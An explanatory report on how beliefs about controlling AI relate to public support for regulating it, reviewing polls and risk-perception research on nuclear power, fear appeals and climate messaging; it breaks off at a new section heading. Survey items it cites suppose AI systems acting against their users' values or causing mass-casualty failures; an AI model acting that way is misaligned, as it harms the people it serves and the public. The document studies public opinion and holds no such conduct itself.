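# How beliefs about control over AI affect public support for regulating it

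## What controllability means and how surveys measure it

People judge a risk partly by whether they think anyone can control it. Psychologists define perceived controllability as how far people believe someone can prevent, steer or stop a hazard, whether or not anyone really can. They have studied it since the 1970s for hazards such as nuclear power.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a difficult case because experts disagree about how controllable it is. Some researchers and campaigners warn of an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. They worry about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general systems and the even more capable ones that companies are trying to build, and most of all about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Other people expect developers to keep such systems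 under control, and others think that nobody can stop them from being built.

Pollsters have asked the public about both the dangers of advanced AI and the laws governments are debating. People who think AI is less controllable may fear it more and want more regulation, but this may be true only for some kinds of control. The results also depend a good deal on how pollsters word their questions.

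### Control by whom

Personal control is a person's belief that they can avoid or limit their own exposure to AI. The Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 5,023 US adults how much control they thought they had in "whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% claimed a great deal or quite a bit of control, 30% some, and 57% not much or none. About six in ten wanted more. People answering this question are probably thinking of chatbots, phones and customer service lines. Pew later asked Americans a narrower question, whether they have a say when a doctor uses AI, and reported the results in *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026). Neither question has much to do with catastrophic risks, since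 avoiding chatbots would not protect a person from an AI-made pandemic.

Technical control is the belief that the people who build and run an AI system can steer it and stop it. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked 1,099 US adults whether they trusted an AI's makers to be able to control "all current and future versions" of it. Only 27% did, according to its *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. This wording sets a high bar, because someone who thinks OpenAI can control its present chatbots but doubts that it could control a superintelligence ought to answer no. Agreement was higher on a looser question in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), where 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". That question is about obedience, though, and a perfectly obedient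 system could still do great harm if people misused it.

Governability is the belief that laws or international agreements can change the outcome. The 2023 survey also included a similar question, on whether governments "have the power to regulate the development of AI". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of that survey, scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The average was 4.84, slightly towards "yes". The paper gives the same average for the question about creators, which looks like a mistake, because the combined score that includes it implies an average of about 3.4. If so, respondents leaned towards thinking that governments could regulate AI and away from thinking that its creators could control it.

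A government can have the power to regulate AI without using it well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, while the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The answers therefore seem to depend partly on how people feel about whoever is in office. The question also doesn't cover what other countries do. Someone could have full confidence in the US government and still think a US law would change nothing because a laboratory abroad would continue its work.

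A person can hold one of the three beliefs without the others. Someone may be sure that a company could switch off any of its models tomorrow and equally sure that no law will ever make it do so. Researchers do not always separate these beliefs. The 2025 analysis averaged the question on creators' control with two questions on trust in AI companies, and the question on governments' power with one on trust in governments. The researchers noticed the problem with the government measure and reran their models using only the question on trust in governments. The results pointed in the same direction, but the effect was smaller. Trusting a company's motives is also different from believing it is competent, so a result about "industry trust" is only indirect evidence about control.

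### Three ways to ask about catastrophe

The most direct method is to ask for a probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such estimates from the audience of a book talk at Harvard University. The median estimate of existential risk, if developers of advanced AI went ahead unimpeded, was 50% before the event and 70% after it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, and the study had no comparison group of people who missed it, so the figures are weak evidence of what most people believe. The estimates also depend on the word "unimpeded", which rules out intervention by a law or a cautious company, so a respondent with great faith in regulation could still give a high number.

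Most polls use a concern rating instead. In YouGov's *Survey* (2026), conducted that spring, 18% of US adult citizens were very concerned, and 27% somewhat concerned, that AI would end the human race. The figures were almost the same in 2023 (19% and 27%), when YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults. These ratings are hard to interpret because respondents can take "how concerned are you about the possibility" to mean either how worried they are, allowing for the outcome being unlikely, or how bad it would be if it happened.

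The answer scale matters too. YouGov offers two answers that express concern and two that don't. In *People worry AI could dominate humans*, the polling firm Verasight offers three that express concern (extremely, very, somewhat) and only one that doesn't. Verasight found 69% at least somewhat concerned in summer 2025, compared with YouGov's 45%. But Verasight asked about AI "dominating humans", a milder prospect than the extinction YouGov asked about, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the scale.

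Ranking questions ask people to compare AI with other dangers. YouGov's *Survey* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and "robots / artificial intelligence" (16%). These answers don't show how likely people think extinction is, since someone who thinks it nearly impossible can still name three causes. AI's share also depends on the other options, because people have only three picks. 56% of Democrats named climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so it used up nearly half a pick more, on average, for Democrats than for Republicans.

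One person can therefore look alarmed on one measure and calm on another without contradicting herself. Suppose she puts the chance of AI-caused extinction this century at 3%. That is a low answer to a probability question, but she may also be very concerned, because a 3% chance of everybody dying is dreadful. Asked for the three likeliest causes of extinction, she names nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change, but not AI. Her neighbour thinks all talk of extinction is silly and is not concerned at all, yet he picks AI because he has just seen a film about it.

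### What "support for regulation" covers

"Regulation" can mean many things, and the vaguest survey questions measure only whether people want it, or want more of it. YouGov found in spring 2026 that 48% wanted AI much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of US adults thought the government had done too little to regulate it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured agreement, from 1 to 7, that AI "requires regulation". Someone could agree with all of these while thinking of deepfakes or children's homework, and have no view on superintelligence.

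More specific questions run from safety tests and mandatory standards, through laws to slow development down, to an outright ban on systems beyond a certain capability. How many people support a given step depends heavily on what the pollster offers instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, shows this nicely because it paired the options off:

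| Choice offered | Preferred | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban was temporary and covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. A headline could correctly report that either 63% or 21% of voters chose it. The Sentience Institute's 2023 figure of 63% for banning AI smarter than humans came from asking people to agree or disagree with a statement, with no alternative offered, so it probably includes many who would have settled for strict standards.

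The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and attributes this to framing, which means presenting the same issue with a different emphasis or wording. Framing can explain only part of the range because the lowest and highest figures are for different policies. The 59% is for national-security testing, and the 78% is for mandatory standards when the alternative was nothing.

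### Four predictions

There are at least four accounts of what a belief about control should do to support for such laws.

- People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, and they want strict rules for what they dread. The idea goes back to the psychometric model of risk perception, which *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces to Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues in 1978.
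- People who feel powerless in their own lives want a government that restores order. They should favour rules even if they think a catastrophe unlikely.
- People who trust the controls see no need for rules. A person who expects AI companies to adopt good safeguards unprompted has little reason to call for a law.
- People who think that nothing works give up. This is fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, and it should lower support for rules even among the very frightened.

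The competing explanations involve different beliefs about control. Under the accounts based on dread and trust, people who doubt that AI can be technically controlled want more regulation, though for different reasons. Under the account based on a wish for order, people want more regulation because they feel they have little personal control. Under fatalism, people who doubt that AI can be governed want less regulation. A warning that "nobody can control this technology" could therefore raise or lower support, depending on whether readers take "nobody" to mean only the engineers or to include their government.

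This example uses invented numbers and assumes that people's support for a law follows the amount of risk they think it would remove. That amount is the risk they see without the law multiplied by the share they think the law would eliminate. One voter puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks the law would halve it, removing 10 percentage points of risk. A complacent voter also thinks the law would halve the risk, but he puts it at 2%, so he expects the law to remove 1 point. A fatalist puts the risk at 40%, twice the first voter's estimate, but thinks the law would cut it by only a twentieth, or 2 points. He therefore has a fifth as much reason as the first voter to support the law.

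By the same arithmetic, a message can backfire. If an article raises the first voter's estimate of the danger from 20% to 40%, her reason to support the law shrinks unless she still believes it removes at least a quarter of that danger. Polls on catastrophe mostly measure how likely people think it is. Questions on governability come closest to measuring how much of the danger people think a law would remove.

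Real people do not multiply like this. The model also leaves out what the law would cost and every other reason for wanting it, such as wanting order for its own sake or supporting anything that sounds tough on AI companies.

### How to read a survey experiment

An ordinary poll can show that people who doubt that AI can be technically controlled also want more regulation, but not that the doubt causes the support for regulation. A general dislike of technology companies might cause both. A survey experiment can test for a causal effect by giving randomly chosen groups different texts or questions and comparing their answers. Because the groups are random, they should be alike on average in everything else, so a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to what they read.

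Suppose 500 people read a warning about uncontrollable AI, another 500 read nothing, and about half of each group supports a law. The standard error of the difference between the two percentages is √(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 3.2 points. Multiplying by the conventional 1.96 gives a threshold for statistical significance of roughly 6 points. If the warning had no effect, about one such experiment in twenty would still produce a gap at least that big in one direction or the other. A 4-point gap may therefore be due to chance, or it may be a real effect that the experiment is too small to distinguish from chance. For a 3-point gap to be significant, each group would need about 2,100 people.

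Weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, widens the margin of error. The Annenberg survey ran in two halves of about 650 people, and after weighting each half had a margin of about ±4.9 points, compared with ±3.8 under simple random sampling. The two halves would have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling error. Sampling error also affects estimates of change over time. The share saying that government had done too little on AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9% between early spring and summer 2026, but the plausible values for that change ranged from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points over the same period, and the plausible range for that change was well above zero.

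Claims about subgroups deserve the most suspicion. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 people had a margin of error of ±1.6 points overall, but ±4.3 for adults under 30. In an experiment with 500 people per group, a finding that the message worked on young women or independents may rest on a few dozen readers. A researcher who tests a message with no effect on twenty subgroups should expect about one to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

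## Nuclear power, climate change and the research on uncontrollable risks

In the 1970s nuclear power divided the public. Reactors killed very few people in an average year, yet many citizens opposed them.

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from statistics how much risk society tolerates. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. His method assumed that society had already found about the right balance by trial and error. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about this assumption led them and two colleagues to ask people directly.

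### The 1978 study

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) in Oregon and their spouses. Each considered thirty activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only the benefits to society and the rest only the risk of dying. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored everything else in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20.

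Participants then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if they thought it too high, how many times safer the item should become. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice". The answers are therefore an early, crude measure of support for regulation, though a person could want safer reactors without having a particular law in mind.

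Finally, participants rated every hazard for nine traits on seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- how much control an exposed person has
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
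- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study and reprinted its questions. The control question was whether someone exposed to the hazard could, "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury". A cyclist has much more of this personal control than someone living beside a reactor, who has almost none however well the operators run the plant. A respondent could therefore give nuclear power the lowest possible score and still believe that its engineers had complete technical control. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, quote a broader question from a later questionnaire, on whether "proper action" could reduce the likelihood or number of deaths, which would also cover action by a company or government.

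### From nine traits to dread and unknown risk

The nine ratings overlap a great deal. For example, hazards that people call voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind such overlaps.

Fischhoff and colleagues averaged the ratings across participants, giving each of the thirty hazards a score on each of nine traits. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of traits across the hazards. The method uses these correlations to find the weighted combination of traits that accounts for the most variation, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. Each combination is a factor, and a trait's "loading" is its correlation with the factor, from −1 to 1.

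Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978. Later work called them unknown risk, which covers how new, unobservable and poorly understood a hazard is, and dread risk, which covers traits such as catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The table shows the 1978 loadings beside those from Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat of the study, which used data collected in 2013. The signs are set so that a positive loading always links the factor to the trait named in the row.

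| Trait | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed effects | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
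| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

A trait's squared loading on a factor is the share of the trait's variation that the factor accounts for. In 1978, unknown risk accounted for 69% of the variation in control ratings and dread risk for 6%. In 2013, unknown risk accounted for 12% and dread risk for 77%. Dread risk's share of the variation across all nine traits also rose, from 21% to 37%.

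I doubt the data are strong enough to show that Americans came to dread uncontrollable things over those 35 years. The original team's later studies, which used longer lists of traits, already put uncontrollability on the dread factor. Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, *Perception of Risk*, made that version the standard one, with a map of 81 hazards scored on 18 traits. The hazards at the dreaded end seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfair, involuntary and dangerous to future generations. The 1978 result may be the exception. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited only 75 participants, all online, and they warn that neither study is large enough to compare the factors numerically.

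### Why nuclear power came first

Slovic and colleagues compared how four groups ranked the thirty hazards. The League of Women Voters and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first. Members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth. Risk experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth, between railways and food colouring.

The experts' rankings followed expected deaths per year. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of "risk" also reflected traits such as catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. Nuclear power is rated badly on nearly all of these traits. Even in 2013, participants gave it the lowest control rating of the thirty hazards, 2.19 out of 7, and the highest ratings for being involuntary, dreaded and likely to kill.

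The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. This is the main evidence for the prediction that people want strict rules for hazards they dread.

Uncontrollability alone predicts perceived risk much less well than the whole group of traits does. Across the thirty hazards, Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.07 between controllability and perceived risk, compared with 0.68 for dread and 0.71 for fatal consequences. The 2013 participants rated surgery and commercial flights almost as uncontrollable as nuclear power, but they thought handguns, which they saw as much more controllable, were far riskier than surgery or flying.

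Fox-Glassman and Weber found that more controllable hazards seemed riskier once they held the other eight traits constant. This result is fragile because the regression used nine overlapping traits and only thirty hazards, so I wouldn't rely on it much. But it doesn't support the idea that a lack of personal control is frightening by itself.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, and scientists expected few if any later cancer deaths. But it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs. Slovic and colleagues argue that people took the accident as a sign that nobody understood the technology well enough to keep it under control.

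In one study, 78 students rated different hazards on how far an accident that killed one or two people would be a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with a hazard's dread risk, 0.71 with its unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. In another study, 21 women rated ten invented accidents, including a reactor meltdown that killed one person and a bus crash on ice that killed 27. They were more worried by accidents that suggested safety controls had broken down, and thought these deserved more public effort to prevent a repeat, regardless of the number of deaths.

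### A result that did not replicate

In a 1978 study, the riskier participants thought a hazard was, the safer they wanted it to be. The correlation was 0.66 among participants who had judged risks and 0.75 among those who had judged benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of 0.19 and 0.25, which are not statistically distinguishable from zero with thirty hazards. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but, on average, considered that level of risk acceptable.

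If that result is right, people can find a technology frightening without wanting rules for it. But some of the figures are very strange. On average, participants wanted skiing and police work to be about twelve times safer, yet were content to leave smoking as it was. They may have thought, for example, that smokers choose their own risk, but so do skiers. An error in matching the numbers to the hazards would produce the same kind of pattern. I would give the lack of correlation less weight than the factor analysis until someone tests it again with a larger sample.

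### Averages make the model look better than it is

The most serious criticism is that most studies of this kind average ratings across people before analysing them, which hides disagreement and inflates the correlations (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007, *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*). One person's careless answer or fondness for extreme numbers has little effect on an average of ninety people's ratings.

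Researchers who average ratings across people usually compare hazards, asking, for example, whether people think nuclear power is riskier than bicycles because they dread it more. Comparing people, by asking whether those who dread nuclear power think it is riskier than their neighbours do, is more useful for learning which citizens will support a law.

Slovic and colleagues had anticipated the objection and reanalysed the ratings of 95 lay people both ways. These are the correlations with perceived risk:

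| Rating | Across hazards, using group averages | Across people, mean of thirty hazards | Across people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Fatal consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Wish for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Dread accounts for about 46% of the differences in perceived risk between hazards (0.68 squared), but only about 6% of the differences in how risky people think nuclear power is. The figure for controllability is too small to distinguish from zero with 95 people. The link between perceived risk and the wish for less risk weakens least in the comparison between people. Those who see more risk in nuclear power also tend to want that risk reduced.

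Slovic and colleagues called this modest support for applying the theory to individuals, and gave a fair explanation for the low numbers. If everybody dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is why they all fear it. They also cited a study of 367 people chosen for their differing opinions, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers. It found many of the same relationships when comparing people that earlier work had found when comparing hazards.

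Bronfman and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a survey in Santiago, Chile. The traits explained less when the researchers stopped averaging, and the drop was about as large when they compared people instead of hazards. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* is more critical, arguing that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained and that its many successful replications prove little because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) replies that the classic factors explain individuals' judgements better than researchers had thought.

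The approach still seems sound to me for predicting which technologies will alarm the public, but it is much weaker for predicting who will be alarmed.

### Is "dread" an emotion?

Another criticism is that the dread factor has little to do with dread. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave 1,838 people from 28 countries either neutrally or emotionally worded versions of the dread questions. The emotional wording mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change estimates of how severe the consequences would be, which had much more influence on people's judgements. Griffiths concluded that the factor is mostly an unemotional measure of severity and that the emotional part is a separate factor concerning control and choice.

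One of the nine original scales asks about a gut reaction, so the questionnaire didn't leave emotion out altogether. In 1978 that scale loaded less strongly on the factor (0.60) than fatal consequences did (0.91), which fits the criticism, but in 2013 it had the highest loading of all (0.90). Griffiths's result could matter a good deal for the study of control. People may judge calmly how bad a disaster would be but become upset at the thought of having no say in it.

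Gregory and Mendelsohn reanalysed ratings that 175 people gave 84 products, technologies and activities in the late 1970s. The expected number of deaths per year strongly predicted how risky an item seemed, but hardly predicted how much people dreaded it. A company that cuts yearly deaths may therefore do little to calm the public. Benefits lowered both perceived risk and dread, and personal enjoyment lowered the perceived risk of technologies in particular. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that people may be wary of things that third parties such as corporations control, but they did not test this. They left the control question out of their analysis because they thought a risk manager could do little to change the answers.

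### Fear with and without a remedy

In all these studies, people rated hazards that somebody could presumably make safer. People may react differently to a threat that seems impossible to stop. Health researchers have studied this the most, because they want to know whether frightening smokers makes them quit.

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the best-known theory of how people respond to frightening messages in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In her theory, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems small, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they ask whether the recommended remedy works and whether they could carry it out. If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger, for example by going for a screening test. If not, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or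 getting angry with whoever is trying to scare them.

If the remedy is a law, believing that it works is close to what the previous section called governability. Witte's theory would predict that a warning about an ungovernable technology makes people avoid the subject.

In a 2000 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour, though the average correlations were small, about 0.1 to 0.2. Behaviour changed most when a strong fear message came with a convincing remedy, and people reacted most defensively when the remedy was weak.

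Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues were less worried about defensive reactions in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a larger meta-analysis of 248 samples and 27,372 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put a typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a remedy worked better, but those without one still helped on average, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired.

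Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reached a stricter conclusion in 2013 by accepting only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did. Very few experiments qualified. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had a remedy they believed in. So there is good evidence that a remedy helps, but only weak evidence that fear backfires without one.

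Most of these experiments also concern remedies a person can use alone, such as a condom or a vaccine. Passing a law takes many people, so a voter has to believe that enough others will support it, that the government will enforce it and, for some problems, that other countries will do the same.

### Climate change and the feeling that it is too late

Climate change is a closer comparison, because the remedies are collective and some people think it is too late to use them. In one early experiment, *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students news articles about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, the dire ending increased scepticism about global warming. The sample was small and the effect depended on a personality measure, so the finding needs further support.

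Later experiments suggest that hopeful messages do not always motivate people. In *Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals* (2020), Brandi Morris and colleagues found that pessimistic endings increased both people's sense of risk and their belief that their own actions could make a difference. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that messages about progress in cutting carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to act, partly because the problem then seemed less dangerous. Good news about a remedy can persuade people both that it works and that somebody else has already applied it.

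The largest test is *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eleven short interventions or a control task. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information online, and effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting.

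A gloomy text about the effects of climate change increased sharing the most, by 12.1%, but people who read it did less of the tree-planting task. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting. Support for policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people described what they were doing to protect the planet in a letter for a child to read in the future. The gains were small and came mostly from people who already believed in climate change. The gloomy text described how bad things would get but didn't argue that nobody could do anything, so the study is better evidence about fear than about hopelessness.

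Jennifer Marlon and colleagues used surveys to distinguish two kinds of pessimism in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019). People who doubted that humanity would do enough were more likely to support climate policies and take political action, while people who thought humans could not affect the outcome were less likely to. People who felt sure that the problem would solve itself, or that God or nature would take care of it, were also less supportive. These are correlations, and people who dislike climate policy for other reasons may use the belief that nothing can be done as an excuse.

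### Wanting somebody to be in charge

Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in *God and the Government* (2008) that people need to see the world as orderly, and that when they feel little personal control, they look for order in something outside themselves. Psychologists call this compensatory control.

Kay and colleagues asked some participants to remember a recent good event they had no control over, and others to remember one they had brought about. Those who remembered lacking control expressed more belief in a God who controls events. In another experiment, remembering a lack of control made people defend their country's social and political system more strongly. In surveys from 67 countries, people who felt less control over their lives wanted the government to take more responsibility. The link was stronger where governments seemed less corrupt, which makes sense if people only give control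 to institutions they expect to use it well.

The experimental evidence has since weakened. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the God experiment in 2018 with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands, having committed to their method in advance. Remembering a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country, and the data favoured no effect. People in the United States who generally felt less control believed more in such a God, but the Dutch data showed no such link. The replication did not test the part of the theory about government, but the government experiment used the same kind of memory task that failed here, so I would not treat its result as established.

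Even if the theory is right, people may not support new laws. Someone who defends the present system because it is comforting could resist changing the rules. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay (2012) found that people who felt an issue was too complex for them became more dependent on the government, trusted the government more to handle it, and avoided learning about the issue. That kind of support puts little pressure on the government to regulate.

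### When each prediction has held

People tend to want the strictest regulation for the technologies they dread most, and nuclear power is the standard example. The link between dread and support for regulation is much weaker in comparisons between people than in comparisons between hazards. Uncontrollability has contributed to this link mainly as one of a group of traits that includes catastrophe and death.

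Surveys in many countries support the prediction that powerless people want a government to restore order, especially where people trust the government. The evidence that powerlessness causes this desire is weaker.

People who trust existing controls seem to want fewer new ones, though the evidence is indirect. In the Oregon study in 1978, half of all judgements were that a hazard should be safer. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found only 26%. They think this is partly because regulation and better technology had made many of the hazards safer, and cite the tightening of American pesticide rules in 1996 and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted the gases in spray cans. But their participants were a different kind of group, so the two samples may also have had different standards. The climate experiments on good news about emissions also suggest that people who trust existing controls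 want fewer new ones.

In climate surveys, the belief that no human action could change the outcome has lowered support for climate policy, while doubt that governments will act has tended to go with more support. No experiment covered here has taken people who already fear a catastrophe, convinced half of them that no law could prevent it, and asked both halves how they would vote.

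## The 2018 US survey that put AI near the bottom of fifteen global risks

Forty years after the Oregon study of nuclear power, bicycles and handguns, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford asked Americans to judge AI alongside other global risks. YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) also covers subjects from workplace automation to an arms race with China.

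They took fifteen global risks from a World Economic Forum report and reworded them for lay readers. Each respondent saw a random five, so 573 people judged the AI item. The wording, given in their *Appendix B*, was intended or unintended consequences of AI that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". People first picked the chance of each risk happening within ten years, from seven bands between under 5% and over 95%. They then rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). These are some of the averages from *Appendix C*:

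| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Impact, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

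AI and synthetic biology tied for the lowest likelihood rating among the fifteen risks. AI had the second-lowest impact score, just above failure to address climate change, a difference well within sampling error.

AI's average score was low largely because many respondents expected it to do little harm. In the survey, 22% expected minimal or minor harm from AI, compared with 6% for a conflict between major countries. About 15% thought the harm from AI would be catastrophic, the same share as for such a conflict, and another 15% said they didn't know.

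The 45% likelihood given to AI is useful only for comparing it with the other items. Taken literally, the answers imply that about eight of the fifteen risks would happen within a decade, each badly affecting at least a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have answered near the middle of the scale. The ranking was not a good forecast either, since respondents put the spread of infectious diseases fourth from the bottom for likelihood and Covid-19 arrived within two years.

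### A small danger or a distant one

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that AI may have ranked low because the average American did not regard it as a serious global danger, or because people worried about much more advanced AI but did not expect it to cause harm within ten years.

Other answers partly support the idea that people saw the danger as distant. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Of their respondents, 12% thought the effect would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and another 22% thought it would be bad on balance. But the median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. The idea therefore holds only if people expected the machines within the decade and the harm some years later.

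Respondents were more worried when asked about thirteen problems specific to AI. One was that critical AI systems, including military ones, would fail and cause accidents that kill at least a tenth of humanity. On average, people put the chance of this problem affecting large numbers of people worldwide within ten years at 58%. That seems inconsistent with the 45% for harmful consequences of AI in general, which would include such a failure. The two questions differ in wording, but the other items on each list probably matter too. AI may seem a remote danger next to hurricanes and cyber attacks, and a list of only AI problems lacks that contrast.

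People nevertheless rated this deadly failure the least important of the thirteen problems for governments and companies to manage, at 2.47 out of 3. AI that acts against its users' values, and might physically hurt somebody while doing a job, scored slightly higher, at 2.55. Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents rated outcomes as less important if they thought them unlikely.

### Concern about AI and the fear of nuclear war

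In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 42% of the public would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Climate change and an asteroid impact also ranked above AI.

That same spring, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned about each of nine possible causes of human extinction. Nearly half were concerned about AI, which ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (two-thirds each) and a pandemic and climate change (just over half each). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine.

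People can also express concern about something, and want it regulated, without often thinking about it. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, 72% said little or not at all. Yet 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In the 2018 survey, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both required careful management.

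Some people may be embarrassed to admit that they fear extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, but on average they guessed that 18% of Americans thought so. Respondents may instead have overestimated other people's fears, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which explanation was right.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys that compare AI with other dangers and found few, none from the previous year. In one from early 2023, 28% of Americans and 20% of Britons saw a real risk that AI would cause a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years. Larger shares saw a real risk from every other danger on the list. The reviewers warn that surveys that ask only about AI can make it seem to matter more to people than it does.

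### What Germans thought of 71 predictions

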